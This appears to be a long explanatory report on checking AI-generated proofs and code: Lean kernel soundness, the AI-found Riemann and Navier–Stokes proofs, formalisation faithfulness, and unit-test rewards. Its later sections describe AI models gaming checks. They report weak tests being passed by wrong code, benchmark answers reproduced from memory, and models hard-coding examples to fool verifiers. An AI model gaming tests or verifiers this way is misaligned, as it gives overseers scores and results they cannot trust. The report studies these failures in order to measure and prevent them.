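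The guarantee depends on the assumption that set theory is free of contradictions. Some assumption of this sort is unavoidable, since Gödel showed that a consistent system of this strength can't prove its own consistency. There were already reasons to think that Lean's logic was sound. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, cites a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner that shows how to translate set theory into a close relative of Lean's logic and back, given some extra axioms about very large sets. Con-leche's proof also covers the program that applies the logic, which is where the July bugs were.

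Lean's official kernel checked con-leche's consistency proof, so the check is somewhat circular. A kernel bug could in principle have let a faulty proof through, but only if the proof triggered the bug, and other checkers can recheck it.

The compiler and runtime used to build con-leche could also contain errors. According to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, then proved that the translation, called con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. Lean's compiler and Rust's are unlikely to share the same fault, so a proof that passes both programs is much less likely to have been accepted because of a compiler error. Though verified, con-leche is still fast enough to check all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads.

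The remaining change concerned where proofs are checked. Compiling Lean code can run programs contained in that code, and such a program might tamper with a kernel running in the same process. Release notes from Lean (2026) describe a kernel bug that a malicious program could exploit only when it shared a process with the kernel. Patrick Hulin found the bug with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, and it was fixed on July 22. It is safer to export the finished definitions and proofs to a file that contains only data, and to give that file to a separate checker. Since October, a single Lean command has been able to export a project and recheck it in a sandbox, which limits what a program can do to the rest of the machine. A stricter setting uses all the kernels that come with Lean.

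### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

The zeta function assigns a value ζ(s) to complex numbers s and is closely related to the distribution of the prime numbers. Its zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on are called trivial. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that every other zero has real part 1/2. If he was right, the count of primes up to a given size stays as close to its expected value as it possibly could, and thousands of published results depend on the conjecture.

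On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude. He released it as an archive of Lean code, without a paper. The archive has 175,187 files and about 17 million lines, and its five main theorems include the Riemann hypothesis and the corresponding statement for Dirichlet L-functions, a related family of functions. Referees could not have read that much code in a reasonable time.

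Eight days earlier, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, had set out four questions to ask about any Lean proof, particularly one written by AI:

1. Does the Lean statement match the informal statement?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a bug in the kernel?

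On November 21, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all four in the proof's favour.

**The statement.** Alpöge did not have to write a new definition, because Mathlib already had one, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted. In ordinary notation, it requires that for every complex number s,

if ζ(s) = 0, s ≠ 1 and s ≠ −2(n + 1) for every n = 0, 1, 2, …, then Re(s) = 1/2.

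The last condition on s removes the trivial zeros, and s ≠ 1 removes the one point where the zeta function has no ordinary value. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) mentions that volunteers combined the proof with earlier Lean work to derive Robin's inequality, which concerns sums of divisors and is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. This is further evidence that the formal statement is not accidentally weak, because the derivation would probably have failed if it were.

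Few large results are this easy to state in Lean. Axiom Math had formalised the classification of finite simple groups, for which the essential definitions take up about 5,600 lines. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of them carefully. The best evidence that the formal statement was right was that Axiom's system had proved it.

Compiling Lean code builds the whole project and reports any errors. Large projects can be hard to compile. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend him one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. For the Riemann proof, dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same export file.

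A project can compile without errors and still prove something other than its advertised result. For example, the code might redefine a key term somewhere in its 17 million lines so that the final theorem becomes trivial. To rule this out, volunteers wrote a short "challenge" file that stated the theorems without proofs and imported only Mathlib. Lean's Comparator tool then matched the challenge against Alpöge's code. According to Lean's documentation, the user also gives the tool a list of permitted axioms. A separate program, con-leche, made the same match in its own comparison mode. The theorems used only the three standard axioms, and the project's 8,322 Mathlib files were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones.

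**The kernel.** Andrew Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, kept a public log of checks at MIT. Most of them finished on the day of the announcement:

| Time (UTC) | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 16:43 | Compile all 175,187 files | No errors |
| About 18:17 | Lean's kernel, on every compiled file | All accepted |
| 19:05 | Nanoda, on the exported proof | Accepted after 28 minutes on 80 threads |
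| 21:19 | Con-leche, on the exported proof | Accepted after about 3 minutes on 64 threads |
| 21:19 | Con-leche, comparing the statements | All five theorems match |
| About 21:55 | Lean4lean, on every compiled file | All accepted, five of them after an increase in the step limit |

The exported proof file was about 61 gigabytes. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean could not process it because they didn't support a type used in the proof, though a newer con-leche did. Con-leche's consistency proof rules out false acceptances, but it does not guarantee that the program can handle every valid proof.

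The Lean and Mathlib communities list Lean's official kernel among the programs that had checked the export by November 21, but Maier reports that the kernel's run over the full export was still unfinished the next morning. The kernel had already accepted every compiled file, so the unfinished run left only a small gap in the checking, which a shorter version of the proof soon narrowed. On November 25, Luke Sernau, with colleagues at Anthropic and Claude, published a rewritten proof of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that all six kernels available with Lean accepted the shorter proof after a five-hour run, and that its theorem statements are identical to the original ones.

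Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, writes that the proof could be wrong only if all the checking programs had unnoticed bugs. This is nearly right, but it assumes that the formal statement expresses the problem correctly, which people had to judge by reading and understanding it. Since the statement was short and familiar, very little doubt remains about the result.

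### A proof that people cannot yet follow

The checks establish that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but they don't give mathematicians an explanation they could learn from. Alpöge admits to not having mastered large parts of the mathematics. A version in ordinary language ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge decided not to publish it because nobody could read it. The Lean code has no comments.

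Work on a readable account began immediately. By November 22 Rubinstein had produced a 265-page guide with the help of several AI models. It derives the hypothesis from one main inequality and some simpler estimates, then reduces that inequality to thirteen assumptions. The guide doesn't prove any of the thirteen outright, so a reader still has to rely on the Lean code for the hardest part. Alpöge expects the argument to become much simpler. The shortened 76,000-line version of the code is an encouraging sign, though a short formal proof can still be hard to understand.

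A rival proof announced the same day had the opposite problem, because people could study the argument but could not yet tell whether it worked. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) recounts that Alessandro Masullo had written the 940-page draft without AI and that the mathematician Brian Conrad had been reading it for months. Within about eight hours of the draft going online, people using AI models had reported problems in it. The Navier–Stokes proof also raised the question of how much mathematicians should mind being certain of a result without having an explanation for it.

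### Stronger optimisers and stronger checkers

A checker that catches most honest mistakes may still fail against a powerful search. Suppose each of two checkers wrongly accepts one false proof in 10,000, and their errors are independent. A false proof picked at random would then pass both about once in 100 million cases. But an optimiser can try huge numbers of candidates and keep whatever passes, so the checkers are reliable against it only if it can't find any false proof that both accept.

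Breitner had not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone explicitly asked it to. That is somewhat reassuring, but some exploits would be harder to notice than a disproof of Collatz. Most mathematicians believed the Riemann hypothesis, so the conclusion of a false proof would not have made them suspicious. The same goes for a false proof of a minor lemma in a huge library.

Proof checkers have an advantage here because their rules are completely explicit. Anyone can write another checker for the same rules, and each additional checker with different bugs reduces the number of false proofs that can pass them all. People can also prove that a checker is sound, which means no false proof can pass it if the assumptions hold and the computer runs the program correctly.

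Neither method works as well for a learned grader. Repeated examinations by one model, as in DeepSeekMath-V2, share that model's blind spots, and adding a different model would help only to the extent that its blind spots differed. Nobody could prove that a grader always recognises a good explanation, because nobody has exactly defined what a good explanation is.

More checking takes more computing, and formal proofs are growing quickly. De Moura mentions one project of more than 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of over a billion. The current method of exporting everything to external kernels can't handle those sizes. Lean's developers are working on more compact export files and on ways to recheck a project in stages.

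## The Navier–Stokes proof: meeting the official statement and missing the intended question

A proof checker can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but people still have to decide whether proving that statement answers the question they care about. In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that met the official conditions of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. Within two weeks, specialists objected that the proof answered a less interesting question than the one most of them had been working on.

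### The problem and its four options

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. At each place and time, the fluid has a velocity u and a pressure p. The main equation applies Newton's second law to a small parcel of fluid:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = ν∆u − ∇p + f

The left side is the parcel's acceleration. Its velocity changes because the flow changes over time and because the parcel moves to places where the flow is different. On the right, ν∆u is the effect of viscosity, a kind of friction that evens out differences in speed between neighbouring parcels. The term −∇p is the push from high pressure towards low pressure, and f is any outside force, such as a spoon stirring the fluid. A second equation, ∇·u = 0, means that the fluid can't be compressed.

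The open question was whether a three-dimensional flow that starts out smooth, with no jumps or kinks, always stays smooth. If it doesn't, it could blow up, meaning that the speed somewhere grows without limit in a finite time. Real water can't do that, so the equations would no longer describe a real fluid. Viscosity smooths the flow, while the term (u·∇)u can concentrate it, and nobody knew whether viscosity was always enough to prevent a blowup.

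The official statement, which Charles Fefferman (2000) wrote for the Clay Institute, asks for a proof of any one of four claims, in order to give solvers "reasonable leeway":

| Option | Where the fluid is | Outside force | Claim to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | All of three-dimensional space | None | Every smooth start leads to a flow that stays smooth forever |
| B | A box that repeats in every direction | None | The same as A |
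| C | All of three-dimensional space | Any smooth force that fades with distance and time | For some smooth start and some force, no flow stays smooth forever |
| D | A box that repeats in every direction | Any smooth repeating force that fades with time | The same as C |

A and C could both be true. Fluids might always stay smooth when no force acts on them, even if a carefully chosen force could make one blow up. A proof of C can therefore meet the official conditions without settling what happens when there is no force.

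### A force made to fit the flow

OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* proves statement C, and statement D follows from the same construction. For every positive viscosity, the paper describes a fluid that starts at rest and is driven by a smooth force acting only in a limited region for a limited time. The fluid's speed grows without bound as time approaches 1, while its total kinetic energy stays below a fixed limit.

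The construction works backwards. Instead of choosing a force and calculating the flow, OpenAI chose the flow and defined the force as whatever is left over:

f = ∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u − ν∆u + ∇p

With this definition, any incompressible flow satisfies the equation. If the official statement had allowed any force at all, a solver could have written down a flow that speeds up without limit and defined the force as whatever was left over. That solution would have been trivial, like the sorting program that always returns an empty list. Fefferman's requirement that the force be smooth rules this out. Individual terms on the right become infinite as the flow blows up, but they must cancel so that their sum, and every rate of change of that sum, stays finite.

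The flow is a spinning column of fluid that shrinks towards a point. Fluid spirals inwards, spins faster as it approaches the axis and escapes along it. If τ is the time left before the blowup, the column's radius shrinks in proportion to τ^(1/2) and its speed grows in proportion to τ^(−1/2−h), where h is a fixed number between 0 and 1/100. When τ has shrunk by a factor of a million, the column is about 1,000 times narrower and its fluid moves 1,000 to 1,150 times faster. The energy in the column still falls towards zero, because its volume shrinks faster than the square of the speed grows.

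On its own, this column would need an infinite force in the region where it joins the calmer fluid around it. OpenAI therefore added rapid ripples there. A tiny push from the outside force starts each ripple, which then grows by drawing energy from the surrounding flow. The ripples' velocities average to zero around the axis, but the ripples still carry momentum. OpenAI arranged them so that this transfer of momentum cancels the part of the required force that would become infinite. After further corrections, only a smooth force remains.

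*Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, Howlett's article in *Scientific American*, collects specialists' reactions. Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago considered the Clay problem settled but the main problem about the equations still open. Most research groups had been looking for a blowup that a fluid could produce by itself. Diego Córdoba, who helped develop the method of building a force to cause a blowup, replied that every known fluid is subject to some outside force. That is a fair defence of allowing forces in general, but the force in OpenAI's proof is tailored to one flow and resembles nothing in nature.

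Howlett calls option C a loophole. The word fits the specialists' view of the problem better than it fits the official statement, because Fefferman included the force on purpose. The prize also depends on human judgement, because under the Clay Mathematics Institute's prize rules (2022), the institute alone decides whether a solution satisfactorily answers the official description. Three days after OpenAI's proof, the institute wrote in its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that its review would be "deliberately unhurried".

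The specialists who complained wanted to learn whether a fluid's own motion is enough to cause a blowup. Their complaint has little to do with practical use. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026), writing a few days before the proof appeared, pointed out that engineers and weather forecasters already know from experience how well their simulations work. A blowup, forced or not, would not radically change those simulations.

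### The case without a force

Nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol (2026) showed in *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations* that the company's method could not answer that question. They proved that a flow can't blow up under a real-analytic force if it shares two features with OpenAI's: its core is perfectly symmetrical around its axis, and its average around the axis obeys particular limits on how fast it can grow in different directions.

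Being real-analytic is a stricter condition than being smooth. Near any point, a real-analytic function equals the sum of its power series, so its value and derivatives at that point determine it nearby. The function e^(−1/x²), with the value 0 at x = 0, is smooth but not real-analytic. All its derivatives at 0 are 0, so its power series there sums to 0, yet the function is positive at every other x. Zero force is real-analytic, so the theorem covers the case with no force. If the force is zero near the point where the blowup should happen, the blowup doesn't happen.

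The proof zooms in on the supposed blowup at the rates at which the column shrinks. The equations constrain the resulting limiting flows so tightly that a blowup is impossible. The proof covers only flows with the two features, so it leaves open whether another kind of flow could blow up unaided.

On November 20, 2026, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a proof that one can. They had used AI heavily, and the proof came with a Lean formalisation. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) describes their strategy as one that experts had expected might work. A computer first calculates an approximate flow that repeats a pattern at ever smaller scales. Buckmaster and Alpöge then prove that an exact solution exists close to it.

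The question most specialists had meant was therefore as checkable as option C. A stricter statement would have needed only one more condition, f = 0. But nobody in 2000 knew which version people would be able to solve, and with that condition the institute would have had no prize for a forced blowup, which was itself a hard problem. A designer who accepts several outcomes makes success more likely, but should expect an optimiser to produce the easiest one.

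### When the formal statement is wrong

OpenAI's theorem matched the official statement, which itself missed what most specialists wanted to know. An unfaithful Lean statement is a separate problem.

In the Xena post that set out four questions to ask about a Lean proof, Kevin Buzzard gives a flawed Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, in which aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3. The theorem is about positive whole numbers, but Lean's natural numbers include 0. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the Lean statement is false, though Lean still accepts it as well-formed.

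A false statement like this is fairly harmless when the goal is to prove it, since no proof can pass a sound checker and the failure would prompt someone to look at the wording. A statement that is true but weaker than intended is harder to notice, because its proof passes and nothing in the checker's output shows that anything is missing.

Lean code can also prove a correctly stated result that isn't the paper's main theorem. Buzzard counted 290 theorems with Lean code in OpenAI's October release. For around 38 of them, or 13%, the code doesn't state the main theorem of the paper. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the Lean code proves only one of its corollaries. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but readers who see a link to Lean code may assume that it covers the headline result.

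The Hodge conjecture, another Millennium Prize Problem, is hard even to state in Lean, as is the classification of finite simple groups. When Buzzard wrote the post, a proposed formal statement of the conjecture relied on more than 10,000 lines of new code because Mathlib lacked several of the definitions it needed.

Error rates vary widely with the material and the translator. AlphaProof's translator got 60% of its Olympiad test right, but Meta's textbook project, which produced about 45,000 Lean declarations, did much worse in places. Meta reported that its system had formalised 56% of the target statements in one book, but a reviewer from the Lean community could not find a single formalised statement from that book without a fatal error. Other AI models had done most of the checking for faithfulness, and they had approved translations that the reviewer rejected.

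In *The Faithfulness Gap*, Mohammad and Sheikh (2026) measured how well different methods catch Lean statements that are unfaithful to the informal statements they formalize. Their benchmark has 2,183 pairs of informal and Lean statements, labelled by the kind of error, if any, such as a dropped assumption or a reversal of "for every" and "there exists". Lean's check that a statement is well formed caught 41.2% of the unfaithful statements, and a language model acting as a judge caught 63.3%. Mohammad and Sheikh's method caught 89.6% and wrongly flagged 3.0% of the faithful ones.

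Their method tests what a formal statement implies. A language model writes some consequences that should follow from the informal statement and some that should not, and they use Lean to try to derive each one from the formal version. For Buzzard's example, the test could include the claim that 0³ + 0³ ≠ 0³, which follows immediately from the faulty statement but doesn't follow from the real Fermat's Last Theorem.

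If a translator got 60 of 100 statements right, and the method performed as it did on the benchmark, the method would accept about 58 faithful statements and 4 unfaithful ones. That would be a large improvement, but about one in fifteen accepted statements would still be wrong. Results on real translations could be worse, because the method checks specifically for the kinds of error in the benchmark.

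The underlying definition also has a problem. Mohammad and Sheikh treat two statements as equivalent if Lean can prove that each implies the other. But any two proved theorems imply each other in this sense, because a statement that is already proved follows from anything. "There are infinitely many odd numbers" would count as equivalent to "There are infinitely many primes". In practice, Lean has only 30 seconds and a limited set of tools for each test, so the method mostly finds implications between closely related statements. This helps, but it makes the result depend on how hard an implication is to prove, which is only a rough guide to whether two statements mean the same thing.

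### Whether any program can always translate faithfully

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that the problem goes beyond the errors of current models. They distinguish two tasks. In one, people supply a correct formal statement and an AI turns a written proof into a Lean proof of it. In the other, an AI has to translate a whole text faithfully, including the definitions, intermediate results and arguments.

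An AI can succeed at the first task without preserving the written argument. Bastounis and colleagues gave a ChatGPT model a "proof" that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof factorised the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but the correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1). The model used the correct one without saying so and returned a valid Lean proof, which could lead a reader to believe, wrongly, that Lean had checked the written proof.

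Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences between the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. In one lemma, the paper controls the first m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another function, while the Lean version they compared needs m + 5. Elsewhere, the Lean code proves a different bound on the effect of pressure by a different argument. Neither difference affects the final theorem, which Lean has checked. They don't claim that the written proof is wrong, but they conclude that the Lean proof doesn't show that it is right. An AI trying to get a proof past Lean has no reason to keep to the original argument, and has a reason to abandon that argument if it is wrong.

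For the second task, they prove an impossibility result. Suppose a textbook contains a numbered list of polynomials and picks out number e, written pₑ(n, x₁, …, xₖ). It then defines nₑ as the smallest natural number n for which the equation pₑ(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers. Finally, it defines rₑ = 1/(nₑ + 1) and observes that

(rₑ + 1)² = rₑ² + 2rₑ + 1

The algebra is trivial, but the sentence makes sense only if nₑ exists. It doesn't exist for the polynomial x₁ + x₂ − n, because x₁ = n and x₂ = 0 is a solution for every n. A faithful translator should refuse to translate the sentence in this case, but a careless one could use a Lean function that returns the smallest member of a set, or 0 if the set is empty. Then nₑ would be 0 and rₑ would be 1, and Lean would accept the result because 4 = 1 + 2 + 1.

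To get every such case right, a translator has to determine, for each polynomial in the list, whether nₑ exists. Earlier mathematicians showed how to turn a program and its input into a polynomial equation that has a solution exactly when the program halts on that input. Some n therefore leaves the equation without a solution exactly when some input makes the program run forever. Bastounis and colleagues prove that for k ≥ 9, no program can decide this in every case, even with a perfect solution to the halting problem, the problem of telling whether a given program halts on a given input. They can make the problem harder without limit by adding more layers of "for every" and "there exists" to the definition of nₑ.

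The theorem assumes that the translator must always answer, either with a faithful translation or with a verdict that none exists. It does not apply to a translator that can also answer "I can't tell". Such a translator might handle nearly all ordinary mathematics and decline only strange cases like this one. It could also ask the author to prove that nₑ exists, or write the Lean theorem with the existence of nₑ as an explicit assumption. The explicit assumption would show readers what the result depends on, though some people might not call the translation perfectly faithful.

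Like other worst-case results, the theorem also doesn't estimate how often errors occur in practice. Meta's textbooks failed for more ordinary reasons than the limits of computation, and better models or more careful reviewers could have prevented many of the errors.

Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean guarantee still holds when people check only the final statement and its definitions. The AI can replace every step of the written proof, and the theorem is still true if the checker is sound. But the guarantee doesn't cover the written paper, so a mathematician who wants to reuse OpenAI's bound with m + 4 derivatives can't cite the Lean code as evidence for it. Faithfulness at every step matters most for a shared library, where other people will build on each definition and intermediate result.

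### Solved problems as a proxy for understanding

Even a statement that captures the intended question leaves out much of what mathematicians want from a proof. On September 11, 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, launched a declaration called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. In a passage quoted by Bastounis and colleagues, the medallists call problem-solving "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of conceptual understanding and insight. They fear that producing true-or-false verdicts ever faster could destroy the conditions in which new ideas develop.

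Tao (2026) had made the same point four days earlier in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term*. Tao wrote that without the understanding that comes from solving it, even the Navier–Stokes problem matters far less to mathematics than popular accounts suggest. The Clay Institute's announcement is consistent with this view because it describes the prize problems as challenges that push people to develop new structures and methods.

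Solving problems used to be a good proxy for new understanding because a person almost always had to understand something new to solve a hard one. Other mathematicians could then learn the idea and use it elsewhere. An AI system can now produce a correct proof before any person understands it, so a solved problem is weaker evidence of new understanding. Tao also worried that a solution generated mainly by AI could "contaminate" the problem as a source of further advances. For example, fewer people might work on a problem once it was officially solved, even if the ideas they could have found were still missing.

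In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) ask whether mathematics is about to be "solved", as many people have said of chess and Go. An obvious weakness of the comparison is that mathematicians use the ideas in one proof to choose and solve their next problems, whereas a game of chess can be won even if nobody understands the winning moves.

There is also a good case for valuing the answers themselves, because knowing whether a statement is true tells people where not to spend their time. After November, nobody needed to keep trying to prove that unforced flows always stay smooth. Bastounis and colleagues, who are sympathetic to the declaration, agree that it is useful just to know whether a statement such as the Riemann hypothesis is true.

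A proof that nobody yet understands can also be a starting point for understanding. In the same month, Lei and Ren published *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (2026), a more readable account of part of OpenAI's proof. They claimed no original mathematics but introduced a simpler model that helps explain the core of the flow. By November they had published *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing* (2026), a self-contained proof that simplified both the background flow and the ripples. Constantin and colleagues also learned from the construction, and their theorem explains why a flow of that kind needs its force.

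This work took expert effort after the original goal had been met, and the goal did not require it. Tao ranked three results announced on November 20 by how well people had digested them. The first, a blowup proof for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, came with a paper that people could read. The unforced Navier–Stokes proof had a clear general strategy but still needed a properly written account. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis existed only as Lean code. All three had Lean proofs, so they would have scored the same under a goal that required only a valid formal proof.

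## Code judged by unit tests

A unit test runs code on a chosen input and compares the result with what the programmer expects. Programmers wrote such tests long before anyone trained AI on them, so a large supply already existed. AI developers now use the tests to reward coding models during training and to score the finished models.

### From tests to a reward or a score

The simplest test reward takes about twenty lines of Python. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a function that saves the model's code in a temporary folder and runs the tests on it. The function returns 1 if every test passes, and 0 if any test fails or the run takes longer than three seconds.

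For larger tasks, developers draw on the history of real projects. Programmers propose changes to a project as pull requests, which often fix a reported problem and add tests for the fix. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models, describes how to turn a pull request into a training task. An automated process separates the fix from the new tests and restores the project to its earlier state. The tests must fail on the old code and pass with the original fix. A model then gets the old code and a description of the problem, and earns the reward if its change passes the tests.

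SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, has 500 tasks of this kind from 12 Python projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the scoring. Each task has one set of tests to check the fix and another to check that the change hasn't broken anything else. The model isn't shown the tests, and its code must pass both sets. The model's score is the share of tasks it passes.

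Unit tests check code on only a sample of its possible inputs, so they don't prove it correct. A function that takes two 64-bit whole numbers has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible inputs, while a typical exercise in MBPP, a widely used set of short Python problems, comes with three tests.

### Changes that pass the tests but not the review

In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a study of whether real projects would accept AI-written code that passes the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. It recruited four maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, who decide which changes go into those projects, to review 296 AI-written changes covering 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The changes came from five models, the oldest from mid-2024 and the newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from late 2025. METR did not tell the maintainers who or what had written each change.

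Maintainers can disagree about what is good enough, so METR also had them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. This time the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. After this adjustment, the models scored on average 24.2 percentage points lower with maintainers than on the tests. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass the tests.

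The maintainers' main reasons for rejecting changes were that they didn't fix the problem, broke other code, or were badly written, for example because they were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* stresses that many rejections were for functional errors, not style. Better tests could catch many functional errors, but a test that only runs the code can't detect that it is hard to read. METR found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude 4 Opus mostly in code quality, which the benchmark doesn't measure.

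METR does not claim the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. They had only one attempt, whereas a human developer usually revises code after a reviewer comments on it. Better prompting might also have solved many of the problems. However, METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which made the review easier than a real one. The study gives good evidence that a test score overstated how much of these models' work was ready to use. It gives only weak evidence about whether the gap is growing, because that result depends on which models METR includes, and newer models may do better.

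In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) examined functional errors by generating plausible but wrong code changes and writing stronger tests to expose them. Among the 30 best agents, 19.78% of the changes that had passed the original tests failed the new ones. The leading agent's score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%, which moved it to fifth place.

### Correct changes that fail the tests

In February 2026, OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified for tests that reject correct code. The audit covered 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or the description for 59.4% of the problems.

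The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was tests that accepted only one way of writing the solution. In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description doesn't mention. A model that fixes the problem but gives the function another name fails before the tests run. In another 18.8% of the problems, the tests required features that the description left out. One description covers a single bug in a function, but its tests come from a pull request that fixed three.

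Unit tests can reward a model because its training data contained the answer. The tests for one benchmark task require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning showed that it had memorized this parameter from the software's release notes. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem descriptions, and stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

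The 59.4% applies only to problems that o3 often failed, which are the most likely to have faulty tests. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set, compared with Epoch AI's estimate that 5% to 10% of the set is flawed. METR's maintainers also reviewed changes that had failed the tests and found valid ones for only 1 of 27 tasks, though this sample was small and not random. METR counted valid changes that the tests had actually rejected, while OpenAI counted tests that would reject valid changes if someone wrote them.

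OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that one too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken, some because the tests are too strict and others because they let incomplete fixes through. OpenAI suggests that the problem arises because the tests come from pull requests, where programmers write them to check one specific change, not to define every acceptable solution.

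The two kinds of error can be hard to separate. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) compared the results of 134 submissions to SWE-bench on a sample of 49 tasks. Submissions solved 63.5% of the tasks whose tests the audit had flagged for accepting wrong changes, and 25.7% of the rest. Most of this difference arose because the unflagged group included tasks that were close to impossible to pass, so it does not show that submissions were exploiting weak tests. Among the 39 tasks that could be passed, 35 had tests that accepted a wrong change.

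### Adding more tests

Adding tests can lead to fewer incorrect programs being accepted but more correct ones being rejected. On one problem in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026), extra tests cut the share of incorrect solutions that passed from 20.28% to 3.00%, but the share of correct solutions that passed also fell, from 100% to 80.52%. On other problems, the new tests used inputs that the task had ruled out, or inputs so large that correct programs ran out of time. The paper recommends removing the worst generated tests before training.

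This trade isn't obviously worth making. If the errors were random, the average difference in reward between right and wrong solutions would be 1 − 0.20 − 0 = 0.80 before the change and 1 − 0.03 − 0.19 = 0.78 after it, so training would gain nothing. But a weak test's errors are systematic, since it accepts the same wrong program every time.

In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) tested whether models learn to exploit such errors. Zhang trained two copies of a small coding model on the same 250 MBPP tasks, rewarding one copy with the original tests, about three per task, and the other with a separate set of about 105 per task. The weak tests inflated the reward by 8.37 percentage points. Zhang audited the solutions that passed the weak tests but failed the strong ones, and confirmed that about half were wrong. The others included correct programs that the stronger tests had rejected.

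Yet the two copies performed almost equally well on new tasks. The copy trained on strong tests scored only 0.20 points higher, and Zhang could rule out an average advantage of more than about 0.75 points. The rate of false acceptance did not grow during training, and the untrained model already produced the same kinds of wrong answer. Two other small models gave similar results. For models of this size on short exercises, the weak tests mostly gave a misleading measurement and did little damage to the model. Zhang makes no claim about larger models or longer training.

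Part of the explanation may be that the wrong programs looked like honest attempts and had unrelated mistakes, so nothing a model learned from one lucky pass would help it pass the next task. Training can reinforce a single trick much more when it works on every task.

### Listing the answers instead of finding the rule

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) studied such a trick in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*. They gave a model descriptions of some trains, each labeled as going east or west, and asked it for a general rule that explains the difference. The model wrote its rule as a short logic program, and the examples worked like unit tests for it.

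Suppose train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west. A good answer is "a train goes east if it has a red car." But a model can write "train0 goes east, train1 goes west," which explains nothing. A checker that runs the answer only on the given examples accepts this because it gives the right result for both trains.

Helff and colleagues repaired the check by giving every train and car a new name, so that train0 became t1 and its car became c1, while leaving the colours and other properties unchanged. The puzzle keeps the same structure, so the rule about red cars still works, but the list fails because no train is now called train0. An answer counts as a shortcut if it passes on the original names and fails on the new ones. The test needs only the model's answer, so outsiders can apply it to models whose internal workings are secret.

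Across 1,000 tasks, GPT-5 gave 4 shortcut answers and the much smaller GPT-5 nano gave 368. On the hardest quarter of the tasks, nearly three-quarters of nano's answers were shortcuts. GPT-5 mini gave none at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and more than 80 at high. Some answers disguised a list of individual cars as a rule, such as "a train goes east if it has car0_1 or … or car10_1."

GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and other models that Helff and colleagues believe were not trained on verifiable rewards produced no shortcuts. They conclude that this kind of training causes the shortcuts. The comparison alone can't establish that, because the companies don't publish how they train their models and the models differ in many other ways. Two open models that were trained this way, OLMo-3 7B and 32B, also produced no shortcuts. OLMo-3.1 32B, which had the same training for longer, produced 13.

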